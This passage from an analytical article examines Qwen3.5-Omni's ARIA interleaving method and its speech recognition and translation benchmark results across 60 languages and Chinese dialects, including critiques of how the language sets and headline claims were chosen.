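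The predecessor's Talker did not account for these differences. It had parallel tracks for text and speech, and The Decoder describes the mapping between them as a rigid 1:1. At each step, the Talker took in one text token and produced one frame of speech. A four-second sentence has 50 frames, so if its text has 10 tokens, they all arrive in the first 0.8 seconds. For the remaining 3.2 seconds, the Talker has to keep track of which words it has already spoken. If it loses track, it may skip or repeat a word.

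In other languages, the text can instead arrive too slowly for normal speech. At 12.5 frames per second, the text track delivers 12.5 tokens per second. A person speaking at 150 words per minute says 2.5 words per second, so the text falls behind once words average more than five tokens each. The Qwen team attributes skipped words, wrong pronunciations and unclear numbers in streamed speech to mismatched text and speech rates.

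### How ARIA works

ARIA (Adaptive Rate Interleave Alignment) replaces the two tracks with a single sequence in which text tokens and speech tokens take turns. One rule limits the order. Let T be the number of text tokens in a complete item, such as a sentence and its recording, and S the number of speech tokens. At any point in the sequence, with t text tokens and s speech tokens so far,

s / t ≤ S / T

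In other words, speech may never use up a larger share of its total than text has.

The four-second sentence, with 10 text tokens and 50 speech tokens, has an overall ratio of 5 speech tokens per text token. The sequence must begin with text, since there is nothing to say yet. After the first 2 text tokens, at most 10 speech tokens may follow, which is 0.8 seconds of sound. Any more speech requires a third text token, which raises the limit to 15 speech tokens in total. Once all 10 text tokens are in place, the limit is 50 and the Talker can finish the sentence.

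Now suppose that the same four seconds of speech in another language need 25 text tokens. The ratio falls to 2, and the limits change with it:

| Text tokens so far | Most speech tokens allowed: 10 text tokens in total | Most speech tokens allowed: 25 text tokens in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 |
| 5 | 25 | 10 |
| 10 | 50 | 20 |
| 25 | – | 50 |

A fixed pattern of one text token to five speech tokens would suit the first sentence. In the second, only 10 of the 25 text tokens would have arrived by the end of the four seconds.

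The rule sets only an upper limit on speech, so text can be generated ahead of it. All 10 text tokens could come before all 50 speech tokens. This is useful because the Thinker in Plus generates about 57 text tokens per second, far more than anyone could say in a second.

ARIA's rule prevents speech from getting far ahead of the text on average, but it doesn't tie particular words to particular moments, so it can't guarantee that the right word is always available. For example, if the first two tokens of a sentence are very short words, the rule still allows 0.8 seconds of speech for them, and the Talker has to learn to move on to the next text token sooner.

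### Other ways to combine text and speech

*CTC-TTS* (2026), a paper on another streaming speech system, divides earlier methods into those that align text with sound and those that don't. Many unaligned systems use a fixed ratio of text to audio. The *dots.tts Technical Report* (2026) describes a streaming mode that alternates one text token with one 160-millisecond step of audio until the text ends, then continues with audio alone. Speech can start after a single text token, but the pattern is the same for every language.

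Aligned systems use a forced aligner, which works out when each word in a recording begins and ends, so that the system can place each piece of text next to its sound. *MiniCPM-o 4.5* (2026) uses these timings to divide text among short stretches of time, giving each stretch about as much text as the voice can say in it. This matches text to speech more closely than ARIA does, but it requires timings for the training data. Common aligners need a separate model for each language, and the multilingual aligner in the *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* covers only 11 languages. ARIA needs only two counts for each training item, which makes it much easier to extend to 29 languages.

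The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* does not explain how the Talker determines when to switch in a live conversation. The length of the recording and the ratio are known during training, but in a live conversation the Thinker may still be generating text, and the length of the spoken answer is unknown. The Talker presumably learns typical ratios from its training examples and predicts when to switch. *Uni-Stream* (2026) describes a similar solution for a time-aligned system, in which alignments set the boundaries between pieces of speech during training and the model predicts those boundaries in use.

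### No test of the individual changes

To find out whether a component helps, researchers usually run an ablation: they train two versions of a model that differ only in that component and compare the results. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* contains no ablation of ARIA, the new encoder data, the larger vocabulary or the training against language switching. Comparing Qwen3.5-Omni with its predecessor can't replace one, because too much changed at once:

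| | Qwen3-Omni | Qwen3.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 30 billion parameters | hundreds of billions |
| Audio for training the encoder | 20 million hours (40 million in the Qwen3-ASR report) | 40 million hours |
| Other languages in the encoder's data | 10% | 30% |
| Length of an audio input token | 80 milliseconds | 160 milliseconds |
| Text vocabulary | 151,643 tokens | about 250,000 tokens |
| Audio in the general training stage | 0.77 trillion tokens | 1.99 trillion tokens |
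| Text and speech in the Talker | two tracks | one sequence (ARIA) |

Model size alone may account for much of the improvement in less common languages. The two published versions of Qwen3-ASR went through the same training stages, but the larger one has an error rate of 34.2% in Hungarian and the smaller one 59.5%. Some changes may have made recognition worse. Each audio token now covers twice as much sound, which allows longer recordings but could blur short consonants in fast speech. Without a comparison of the two token lengths, nobody outside Alibaba can tell whether this happens.

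The evidence for ARIA is particularly weak. On a public test of generated speech, Plus has an error rate of 0.99% in Chinese and 1.26% in English, compared with 1.07% and 1.39% for the predecessor. These differences are small, and they reflect all the changes between the two models, not just ARIA. Chinese and English are also poor languages for testing ARIA, since the old vocabulary already handled them efficiently. A better test would be to train the same Talker once with two tracks and once with ARIA, then count the skipped words and misread numbers in languages such as Finnish, Hindi and Urdu.

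## Recognition tests in 60 languages

The broadest evidence on Qwen3.5-Omni's speech recognition is an appendix table in the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*. The Qwen team ran FLEURS recordings in 60 languages through five models: Plus, Flash, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the smaller Gemini 3 Flash, and GPT-4o-Transcribe, a dedicated recogniser from OpenAI. Plus has the lowest average error rate at 6.6%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 7.3%, GPT-4o-Transcribe at 10.4%, Gemini 3 Flash at 10.5% and Flash at 10.8%. But the rates for Plus range from under 1% in Italian to about 20% in Urdu, so the average is a poor guide to accuracy in any one language.

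### Error rates by language

The bands below are based on Plus's error rates. The last column gives the number of languages in which Flash falls into the same band.

| Error rate | Languages, with the rate for Plus (%) | Plus | Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3% | Italian 0.8, Indonesian 1.6, Korean 1.7, Japanese 1.9, Polish 1.9, Vietnamese 1.9, German 2.0, Portuguese 2.1, Cantonese 2.2, Spanish 2.2, Finnish 2.4, Czech 2.6, French 2.6, Malay 2.7, Catalan 2.8, Dutch 2.8, Thai 2.8, Chinese 2.9 | 18 | 9 |
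| 3% to under 5% | Russian 3.1, Swedish 3.1, Turkish 3.1, English 3.2, Romanian 3.2, Ukrainian 3.2, Slovak 3.3, Danish 3.5, Icelandic 3.6, Norwegian 3.9, Macedonian 4.1, Greek 4.7, Hungarian 4.9 | 13 | 11 |
| 5% to under 10% | Galician 5.0, Filipino 5.1, Bosnian 5.4, Croatian 5.4, Slovenian 6.1, Bulgarian 6.2, Kazakh 6.3, Belarusian 6.7, Estonian 6.7, Latvian 6.7, Azerbaijani 7.2, Swahili 9.4, Hindi 9.7 | 13 | 15 |
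| 10% to under 15% | Kyrgyz 10.0, Tajik 10.0, Cebuano 10.5, Afrikaans 10.6, Arabic 11.7, Javanese 11.8, Persian 12.0, Hebrew 12.5, Punjabi 13.7, Gujarati 13.9 | 10 | 8 |
| 15% or more | Asturian 15.8, Kannada 16.0, Bengali 16.2, Marathi 16.3, Malayalam 18.8, Urdu about 20.5 | 6 | 17 |

The Urdu figure, about 20.5%, is an estimate based on Plus's scores for the other 59 languages and its average across all 60, which the Qwen team also gives to two decimals as 6.55%.

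Plus has an error rate below 5% in 31 languages, all of them European, East Asian or Southeast Asian except Turkish. Its error rate is 9.7% or higher in all eight South Asian languages tested, which include five of the six languages in the bottom band. The other models also have high error rates in these languages, and none of the five gets below 18% in Malayalam or 19% in Urdu.

Even the middle bands would have been impressive four years ago. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's recogniser Whisper, gives FLEURS error rates for several versions of the model. The best version at the time had error rates of 13.3% in Czech, 45.4% in Belarusian and over 100% in Bengali, where its output was practically useless. The error rates for Plus in these languages are 2.6%, 6.7% and 16.2%. The two teams may have cleaned up the transcripts differently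 before scoring, but that can't explain gaps of this size.

### What an error rate means for a transcript

In a one-page transcript of 300 words, the expected number of mistakes is 300 times the word error rate (WER). If mistakes fell at random and each sentence had 15 words, the share of sentences without any mistakes would be (1 − WER)^15.

| Language | Error rate of Plus | Mistakes per page | Sentences without a mistake |
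|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.8% | 2 | 89% |
| German | 2.0% | 6 | 74% |
| Swahili | 9.4% | 28 | 23% |
| Hebrew | 12.5% | 38 | 13% |
| Bengali | 16.2% | 49 | 7% |
| Malayalam | 18.8% | 56 | 4% |

In practice, recognition errors cluster in mumbled passages and around unfamiliar names, so more sentences are free of errors than the last column suggests, and those with errors have more of them.

A reader can quote from the Italian page after a quick check against the recording. The Swahili page has a mistake in most sentences. It would be good enough for finding where a speaker brings up a subject, and probably for a summary, but a journalist should listen again before quoting anything. A Malayalam speaker can still follow the Malayalam page if most of its mistakes are wrong endings on long words, but if they are wrong names and verbs, correcting the page may take longer than typing it from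 scratch.

These are also rates for people reading aloud. For a phone call or a meeting, every row of the table would probably be worse.

### Where Plus trails Gemini, and Flash trails Plus

Plus has a lower error rate than Gemini 3.1 Pro in 42 of the 60 languages, a higher one in 17, and the same one in Belarusian. In 20 of the 60, the two are within half a point of each other, which is too small a difference to show which is better on a test set of this size. In the other 40, Plus has the lower error rate in 31 and Gemini in nine.

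Plus has a higher error rate than Gemini in nine languages, including some of the world's most widely spoken. Its error rate in Hindi is 9.7%, more than twice Gemini's 4.5%. It also trails in Arabic (11.7% against 9.2%), Persian (12.0% against 8.9%), Latvian (6.7% against 3.7%) and Estonian (6.7% against 4.9%), and by smaller margins in Kyrgyz, Azerbaijani, Marathi and Bulgarian.

Flash is much smaller than Plus and usually makes more mistakes, but it does almost as well in Hindi and Persian, with error rates of 9.9% and 12.1%. When a large model does little better than a small one, the likely cause is something they share, such as the spelling in their training transcripts. Hindi writers spell many English loanwords in more than one way, and some leave them in Latin letters. If a model learned one convention and the reference transcript follows another, the differences count as errors even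 if the model recognised every word.

Flash's error rate is within half a percentage point of Plus's in 11 languages, including Chinese, English, German, Spanish and Portuguese. The gap is wide in languages with less training data. Error rates are 17.8% for Flash and 6.7% for Plus in Latvian, 16.6% and 6.3% in Kazakh, and 24.6% and 13.7% in Punjabi. The gap is most extreme in Tajik, where Flash gets about two words in five wrong (41.1%) and Plus one in ten (10.0%). The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* lists languages for Plus alone, but Alibaba Cloud's documentation gives the same language count for the whole series, which a customer could take to include Tajik on Flash.

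### What the average hides

Plus leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by about 0.8 points on average, and about 40% of that lead comes from two languages, Tajik (10.0% against 20.4%) and Asturian (15.8% against 23.7%). The medians are much closer, at 4.8% for Plus and about 5% for Gemini.

The average also gives every language the same weight, so Asturian counts as much as Hindi, which has more than a thousand times as many speakers. Weighting by number of speakers would have made Gemini's advantage in Hindi, Arabic and English count for far more. The Plus model would have gained from Bengali and Urdu, but its lead might still have mostly disappeared.

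Other comparisons also show that the choice of languages can change which system wins. *Emilia2* (2026), a paper on a speech dataset, lists published average error rates on FLEURS for Alibaba's recogniser Qwen3-ASR and for Whisper-large-v3. Qwen3-ASR does clearly worse than Whisper on the full set of 30 languages but better on a selection of 12, with 4.90% against 5.27%. In *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a study of live dictation, a Gemini system has the lowest average error rate over ten sets of recordings, 11.8%. Adding an eleventh set, in Urdu, where its error rate is 51.8%, raises its average to 15.4% and leaves it statistically level with four other systems.

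Alibaba's later publications cover far fewer languages. The *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* gives an average error rate of 4.94% on nine FLEURS languages: seven Asian ones, Spanish and Portuguese. This isn't directly comparable with the 6.55% for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, which is an average over a longer list. The *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* also uses nine languages, and names the seven Asian ones as Filipino, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Thai and Vietnamese. Plus averages 2.4% on those nine. The 3.0 report probably used the same nine, in which case Plus did better than Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR, unless the two teams scored the output differently.

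### English on three test sets

English is the only language outside the Chinese family for which the Qwen team reports results on several test sets. One of these is LibriSpeech, which Vassil Panayotov and colleagues compiled from public-domain audiobooks and published in 2015. Its test material has a "clean" part and a harder part called "other".

| Error rate in English (%) | Plus | Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
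|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, clean | 1.11 | 1.30 | 3.36 |
| LibriSpeech, other | 2.23 | 2.43 | 4.41 |
| Common Voice 15 | 4.83 | 5.90 | 8.73 |
| FLEURS | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 |

Gemini makes two to three times as many errors as Plus on LibriSpeech, but has the lowest error rate of all five models on FLEURS. It seems unlikely that Gemini has trouble with clearly read audiobooks. *Emilia2* reports a 2.35% error rate on the same clean LibriSpeech recordings for a version of Qwen3-ASR with only 1.7 billion parameters, running live on two-second pieces of audio.

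The LibriSpeech results probably depend partly on how each model writes out speech. The reference transcripts spell out numbers and keep the wording of old books, while a general-purpose model may tidy up a sentence or write "20" for "twenty". LibriSpeech also includes about 1,000 hours of training material that speech developers have used for years, and a model trained on it has learned the test's conventions. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* doesn't include the transcription instructions given to Gemini, and apart from one conversion of Chinese characters, it doesn't describe how transcripts were prepared for scoring. Without these details, readers can't tell how much of the gap would remain if both models followed the same writing rules.

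The Common Voice result is probably more informative for everyday use, because its speakers recorded themselves on their own equipment. Plus gets about one word in 20 wrong on this test, far fewer than Gemini, but the same doubt about instructions applies.

### Supported languages without a score

Fifteen of the 74 languages on the recognition list aren't in the test. The Qwen team could have tested ten of them with FLEURS, which it was already using: Georgian, Lingala, Lithuanian, Maltese, Maori, Mongolian, Odia (Oriya), Serbian, Tamil and Telugu. The other five, Basque, Esperanto, Interlingua, Norwegian Nynorsk and Uyghur, are not in FLEURS, but Common Voice has recordings in all of them. The team also tested Gujarati, which is not on the report's list.

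The Qwen team calls its selection the "top60" and doesn't explain how it ranked the languages. The number of speakers can't have been the criterion, because the selection leaves out Tamil and Telugu, which each have tens of millions of speakers, and includes Asturian, which has far fewer. A footnote on the translation tests lists Tamil, but the tables have no row for it. The team may have tested Tamil and left out the result. Careless editing would explain the mismatch at least as well, since the same footnote omits Kazakh and Tajik, which have rows in the tables.

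Related languages give a rough idea of what to expect. Tamil and Telugu belong to the same family as Kannada and Malayalam, where Plus has error rates of 16.0% and 18.8%, so rates in the teens wouldn't be surprising for Tamil and Telugu. Serbian should be close to Bosnian and Croatian, both at 5.4%, but Serbians write in both Cyrillic and Latin letters, while the FLEURS transcripts use only Cyrillic. If the model transcribed Serbian in Latin letters, the scoring program would count nearly every word as wrong, even though a Serbian could read the transcript easily.

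Georgian and Basque have no close relatives on the list. *BuzzASR* (2026), which tests recognisers in more than 100 languages on FLEURS and Common Voice, shows how much relatives matter. A Qwen3 recogniser in its comparison has a character error rate of 3.6% in Dutch. The rate rises to 29.8% in Afrikaans, which is similar to Dutch but not on Qwen3-ASR's list, and to 93.5% in Armenian, which has its own alphabet and no close relative among the supported languages. Qwen3.5-Omni does list Georgian and Basque, so its training presumably included some speech in both. It should therefore do far better in them than the Qwen3 recogniser does in Armenian, though only a test can show how much better.

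Adding the ten missing FLEURS languages would probably have raised the average error rate. If Plus had an error rate of 15% on them, for example, its average would rise from 6.6% to 7.8%. The rival models' averages would probably have risen too, so the omission may not have changed the ranking.

### Translation as a second test of understanding

The Qwen team also reports speech translation results, again on FLEURS, in which a model receives speech in one language and writes a translation in another. This is a useful second test because translation depends on the meaning of a sentence, while a model can transcribe the sentence from its sounds alone.

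The score is BLEU, which measures how much of the output also occurs in a reference translation. A program works out what share of the single words in the output match the reference (p₁), then does the same for runs of two, three and four words (p₂, p₃, p₄):

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

B is 1 unless the output is shorter than the reference, in which case B is below 1 and lowers the score. Published scores are usually the result multiplied by 100.

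If the reference is "the ferry leaves the island at seven on Monday morning" and the translation is "on Monday morning the ferry departs the island at seven", nine of the ten single words match, as do six of the nine two-word sequences, three of the eight three-word sequences and one of the seven four-word sequences. The BLEU score is about 42, although the translation is correct. A BLEU score of 40 can therefore be very good, and the score is mainly useful for comparing systems on the same sentences in the same target language.

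The averages cover 58 languages in each direction:

| Average BLEU | Plus | Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From English | 33.8 | 30.4 | 31.8 | 31.8 |
| From Chinese | 21.4 | 18.1 | 19.6 | 19.5 |
| Into English | 37.0 | 33.5 | 37.4 | 36.6 |
| Into Chinese | 38.9 | 35.7 | 39.4 | 38.9 |

The first two rows mostly test how well the models write in the other languages, because every model receives the same English or Chinese speech and understands it well. Plus is ahead in these rows. The last two rows test how well the models understand speech in all the other languages, and Gemini 3.1 Pro is slightly ahead. The Qwen team's main results table averages the two directions, giving 35.4 for Plus and 34.6 for Gemini with English as the partner language, so only the appendix shows that Plus trails in one direction.

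Comparing transcription with translation into English, language by language, changes the picture of where Plus is weak:

| Language | Error rate: Plus | Error rate: Gemini 3.1 Pro | BLEU into English: Plus | BLEU into English: Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 9.7 | 4.5 | 38.8 | 39.3 |
| Arabic | 11.7 | 9.2 | 42.9 | 42.1 |
| Persian | 12.0 | 8.9 | 40.2 | 38.0 |
| Latvian | 6.7 | 3.7 | 33.7 | 38.0 |
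| Estonian | 6.7 | 4.9 | 35.7 | 40.1 |
| Swahili | 9.4 | 9.9 | 35.0 | 42.6 |
| Gujarati | 13.9 | 14.8 | 33.4 | 40.3 |
| Kannada | 16.0 | 16.3 | 26.4 | 33.1 |

In Hindi, Plus makes twice as many transcription errors as Gemini but translates almost as well. In Arabic and Persian, it translates better than Gemini. Many of its extra errors in these languages apparently don't affect the meaning, which fits the suspicion that they are spelling differences. Such errors still matter to someone who wants a Hindi transcript in standard spelling, but hardly matter to someone who asks the model a question in Hindi. In Latvian and Estonian, however, Plus is behind Gemini in both transcription and translation.

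In Swahili, Gujarati and Kannada, Plus transcribes about as well as Gemini or slightly better, but its translations into English score around seven points lower. Swahili spelling follows pronunciation closely, so a model can write down many words correctly without knowing what they mean. But Plus must know a good deal of Swahili, because it beats Gemini at translating English speech into the language, by 36.3 to 32.1. Its weakness may lie in connecting Swahili speech with that knowledge, for instance because its training included many Swahili recordings with transcripts but few with translations.

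Memorisation may also have affected the scores. The English references are the original Wikimedia sentences, which have been on the web for years. A model that has memorised some of them can recognise them from a few words, which would raise its scores into English more than its scores from English. Outsiders cannot tell whether this helped Gemini more than Plus.

Having both models translate correct written Swahili sentences would help explain the gap. If Plus still scored seven points lower, speech recognition would have little to do with it. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* doesn't include this comparison. For now, Plus may transcribe a Swahili speaker's question correctly and still misunderstand it more often than Gemini would.

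The large lead of Plus in transcribing Tajik and Asturian helps people who need text in those languages, but it doesn't mean that Plus captures the speakers' meaning better. Gemini 3 Flash gets 53.1% of the words wrong when it transcribes Tajik and 48.3% in Asturian, but its translations into English score 33.3 and 35.5, not far below the 33.9 and 37.0 of Plus. It evidently captures most of the meaning. Perhaps it writes Tajik in the wrong script or with Persian forms, and turns Asturian into Spanish. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores slightly higher than Plus in translating both languages.

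### The claim of 215 best results

Alibaba says that Plus achieves state-of-the-art results on 215 audio and audiovisual tasks. The Decoder gives the Qwen team's breakdown, in which 156 of the results are for translation and 43 for recognition in particular languages, with the other 16 spread over three groups of benchmarks. Readers can also estimate the number of each kind from the results tables.

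| Kind of task | Best results claimed | Tasks in the published tables |
|---|---|---|
| Audiovisual benchmarks | 3 | 8 |
| Audio understanding and dialogue benchmarks | 5 | 9 |
| Speech recognition benchmarks | 8 | 8 |
| Translation, by language and direction | 156 | 230 |
| Recognition, by language | 43 | 60 |
| Total | 215 | 315 |

FLEURS supplies 199 of the 215 best results, from 156 translation tasks and 43 recognition tasks. Its 60-language average also counts as one more best result among the eight recognition benchmarks. More than nine tenths of the 215 results therefore come from people reading the same few hundred sentences in different languages, rather than from entirely different tests.

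"State of the art" here seems to mean at least as good as Gemini 3.1 Pro, rather than the usual sense of better than any other known system. In the 60-language table, 43 is exactly the number of languages in which Plus has an error rate no higher than Gemini's. In two of these, GPT-4o-Transcribe does better than both, with 2.6% in Chinese against 2.9% for Plus, and 19.7% in Urdu against about 20.5%. Among all five models, Plus is best or joint best in 41 languages. The translation figure follows the same pattern, since Plus beats Gemini 3.1 Pro in about 155 of the 230 combinations of language and direction.

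The Qwen team ran all these tests itself. Its tables show no sign of invented numbers. The averages for the rival models match their individual scores, and the team printed results that don't flatter its model, such as those for Hindi and Swahili. The doubts are about which languages count as the top 60, which instructions the rivals received, and whether training included FLEURS material. The last point could matter a lot for small languages. *FLEURS* (Conneau, Ma and colleagues, 2022) provides about 12 hours of speech per language, most of it meant for training. That is very little for English, but for Asturian or Tajik it may be a sizeable part of all the transcribed speech a developer can find. Training on it would be legitimate and would make the model better at Asturian, but the gain would be largest on speech like that in the test, which is read aloud from translated Wikimedia sentences.

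## Recognition tests in Chinese dialects

Chinese dialects make up 39 of the 113 entries on Alibaba's speech recognition list. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* gives separate error rates for Cantonese and Taiwanese Mandarin, and one pooled rate for regional forms of Mandarin. It gives no rates for Shanghainese, Wenzhounese, Hakka or Southern Min, which Mandarin speakers can't understand without learning them.

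### Results on four collections

All figures are character error rates in per cent.

| Test | Plus | Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| KeSpeech: standard and regional Mandarin | 3.46 | 4.47 | 23.67 |
| Common Voice 15: Mandarin | 3.46 | 4.25 | 8.59 |
| Common Voice 15: Taiwan Mandarin | 2.27 | 2.68 | 6.78 |
| Common Voice 15: Cantonese | 1.95 | 3.45 | 13.40 |
| FLEURS: Cantonese | 2.2 | 3.1 | 6.3 |
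| WenetSpeech: internet recordings | 4.30 | 4.41 | 11.53 |
| WenetSpeech: meetings | 5.84 | 5.51 | 14.21 |

In most rows, Gemini makes two to three times as many errors as Plus. On KeSpeech and Common Voice Cantonese, it makes nearly seven times as many.

*Dolphin-CN-Dialect* (2026), a paper on recognising Chinese dialects, describes WenetSpeech as 10,000 hours of Mandarin, so the dataset has little bearing on dialects. The Cantonese test in Common Voice has about 3,500 recordings, according to *Multimodal Conversational Context for LLM-Based ASR* (2026).

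### What KeSpeech measures

Tang, Wang and colleagues recruited the 27,237 speakers in *KeSpeech* (2021) from estate agents on the Chinese property platform Beike, choosing people born in 34 cities. The agents read snippets of online news, usually 12 to 18 characters long, into their phones. The researchers asked for the local dialect in the first round and standard Mandarin at least two weeks later. The dialects belong to the eight branches of Mandarin, such as Southwestern Mandarin in Sichuan and Yunnan. The test set has 2,000 speakers and about 19,000 recordings.

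Many speakers didn't use dialect when asked. Local listeners judged 589 of the 934 hours from the first round to be standard Mandarin. That leaves 345 hours of regional speech, about 22% of the 1,542 hours recorded in both rounds. Everyone read sentences written in standard Chinese, so the regional speech has local pronunciation but hardly any local vocabulary.

The Qwen team gives only one score for the whole test. If the test portion has the same mix as the full collection, that score is

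E = 0.78 × m + 0.22 × r

where m is the error rate in standard Mandarin and r the rate in regional speech. The best recogniser that Tang and colleagues trained themselves had an error rate of 6.1% in standard Mandarin and about 11.8% on average in the eight regional branches, nearly twice as high. With the same ratio, the 3.46% for Plus would break down into about 2.9% for standard Mandarin and 5.5% for regional speech. One wrong character in 18 is still a good result.

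Gemini's 23.67% error rate is harder to explain. If its error rate on the standard Mandarin recordings were 8.59%, as on Common Voice, it would have to get about three quarters of the characters wrong on the regional ones. That would be surprising, since people who speak standard Mandarin can roughly understand all eight branches.

Formatting may account for part of the gap. Writing "20" instead of the two characters for "twenty" in a 15-character sentence produces an error rate of 13%. But other systems from American companies also have difficulty with KeSpeech. The *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* gives error rates of 24.71% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 26.87% for GPT-4o-Transcribe and 28.79% for Whisper-large-v3, compared with 5.27% for Doubao-ASR, from the Chinese company ByteDance. The three American systems all have error rates below 4.1% on Mandarin in FLEURS, which also contains numbers, so much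 of the gap probably comes from real recognition errors. Gemini may also struggle with accented recordings that local listeners accepted as standard Mandarin.

### Why the Cantonese gap differs between tests

Plus's error rate is 4.1 points lower than Gemini's on FLEURS Cantonese and 11.5 points lower on Common Voice Cantonese. Gemini's error rate is roughly twice as high on Common Voice as on FLEURS, which is normal. In the *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report*, all six systems with scores on both tests have error rates 1.6 to 2.7 times as high on Common Voice. Plus, by contrast, has a slightly lower error rate on Common Voice (1.95%) than on FLEURS (2.2%).

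Common Voice is probably harder because people write Cantonese in two ways. In formal texts they use standard written Chinese, which is based on Mandarin, and pronounce the characters in Cantonese. In messages and comics they write colloquial Cantonese, which has its own words and characters. The encyclopaedic prose in FLEURS is closer to the formal style, while volunteers' sentences in Common Voice are more likely to be colloquial. For example, "He isn't at home" is 佢唔喺屋企 in colloquial Cantonese and 他不在家 in standard Chinese. The two have no characters in common, so a system that transcribes the colloquial sentence into standard Chinese gets an error rate of 100%, even though the meaning is correct.

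Plus may have avoided this problem by training on other recordings from Common Voice, which would have taught it the spellings used there. In January 2026, the larger published version of Qwen3-ASR had an error rate of 7.57% on Common Voice Cantonese. The rate for Plus, published three months later, is about a quarter of that. On FLEURS Cantonese the rate fell less, from 3.98% to 2.2%, and on the WenetSpeech meetings it hardly changed (5.88% and 5.84%). Better recognition alone would probably not lower the error rate on one test so much more than on the others, although the team may also have changed its scoring.

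Differences in script can also inflate error rates. Hong Kong and Taiwan use traditional characters and mainland China uses simplified ones, so a correct transcript in the wrong script is scored as having many errors. *Multimodal Conversational Context for LLM-Based ASR* reports converting the Cantonese transcripts to simplified characters before scoring. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* mentions such a conversion only for a test of singing. Roughly a third of the characters in ordinary text differ between the scripts, so a complete mismatch would have pushed Gemini's error rate well above 13.40%, but occasional switches of script could explain a few percentage points.

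Writing conventions do seem to have lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores in the Qwen team's translation tests. Its BLEU score for translating Cantonese speech into English is 27.7, not far below Plus's 30.3, but for translating the same speech into Chinese it is 21.2, against 36.8 for Plus. Gemini's next-lowest score into Chinese is 33.5, for Azerbaijani, yet it translates Azerbaijani into English less well than Cantonese. It evidently understands much more Cantonese than its score into Chinese implies. It may have written the translations in traditional characters or kept Cantonese words that the Mandarin reference doesn't have.

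A rival's test supports the Qwen team's Cantonese figures for an earlier model. The *Hy ASR 3.0 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese technology company Tencent, gives Alibaba's commercial recogniser Qwen3-ASR-Flash an average error rate of 5.68% on four Cantonese test sets. The Qwen team's results for the larger published version of Qwen3-ASR average 6.6% on the same sets. Tencent reports an overall error rate of 5.45% for Qwen3-ASR-Flash on these four sets and KeSpeech. If that is a simple average of the five, the model's error rate on KeSpeech is about 4.5%, roughly one percentage point above the 3.46% for Plus. Tencent's comparison doesn't include Qwen3.5-Omni.

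### Which of the 39 dialects have a score

The table below matches Alibaba's dialect entries with the published tests. An entry counts as part of KeSpeech if the collection has speakers from the city, province or region that the entry names.

| Published evidence for Plus | Dialect entries |
|---|---|
| Separate test of the variety | 3: Taiwan Mandarin, Guangdong Cantonese and Hong Kong Cantonese (the two kinds of Cantonese share a score) |
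| Pooled KeSpeech score only | 19: Anhui, Chongqing, Gansu, Guangxi, Guizhou, Hefei, Henan, Jinan, Kunming, Lanzhou, Nanjing, Northeastern Mandarin, Shaanxi, Shandong, Shenyang, Sichuan, Yinchuan, Yunnan, Zhengzhou |
| No score; a form of Mandarin | 4: Guangdong Mandarin, Hubei, Tianjin, Wuhan |
| No score; wholly or partly outside Mandarin | 13: Changsha, Fujian, Hainan, Hakka, Hangzhou, Hunan, Jiangxi, Nanchang, Shanghai, Shanxi, Southern Min, Taiyuan, Wenzhou |

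The four untested forms of Mandarin are the smaller concern. Wuhan speech, for example, belongs to Southwestern Mandarin, which KeSpeech covers through Chengdu, Chongqing and other cities. Tang and colleagues explain that most of the vocabulary in every branch of Mandarin is standard, so a model that recognizes standard Mandarin mainly has to adapt to different sounds and tones.

Adjusting for accent doesn't work for Wenzhou speech, Hakka or Southern Min, where many everyday words differ from Mandarin. The word for "child", for example, is *háizi* in Mandarin and *gín-á* in Southern Min. A good KeSpeech score is therefore weak evidence that a model recognizes these varieties well. Plus handles Cantonese well, which is also very different from Mandarin, but there is much more recorded and transcribed speech in Cantonese than in Hakka or Wenzhou speech.

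Public tests for some of these varieties are very new. *WenetSpeech-Wu* (2026) introduced the first one for Wu in January, with 9.75 hours of speech from Shanghai and Suzhou, some of it mixed with Mandarin. The Qwen team could have used it to test Shanghainese but not Wenzhou speech, though there was little time before the release.

### Harder tests of Alibaba's dedicated recognisers

Alibaba also sells models that only transcribe speech, and their error rates can be much higher on other dialect tests than on KeSpeech. The larger published version of Qwen3-ASR has an error rate of 5.10% on KeSpeech but 15.94% on the Qwen team's internal test of conversations in 22 dialects. If Plus's error rate rose by the same factor, it would be about 11% on the internal test.

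Even Sichuanese, a form of Mandarin, can be hard to recognize when people aren't reading news sentences. On WenetSpeech-Chuan, a collection of Sichuan speech, the same version of Qwen3-ASR has an error rate of 11.99% on the easy part and 21.63% on the hard part. The Qwen team published those results in January, but the Qwen3.5-Omni report has no results on this collection.

Southern Min is harder still. *WenetSpeech-Min* (September 2026) introduces a collection of recordings with transcripts in both Southern Min and Mandarin. Qwen3-ASR, which produced transcripts used to train Qwen3.5-Omni's encoder, officially supports Southern Min but gets 34.61% of the characters wrong when transcribing into it. Further training on the collection's transcripts lowers its error rate to 17.59%. Some of that improvement probably comes from learning the collection's spelling, since writers of Southern Min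 often choose different characters for the same word.

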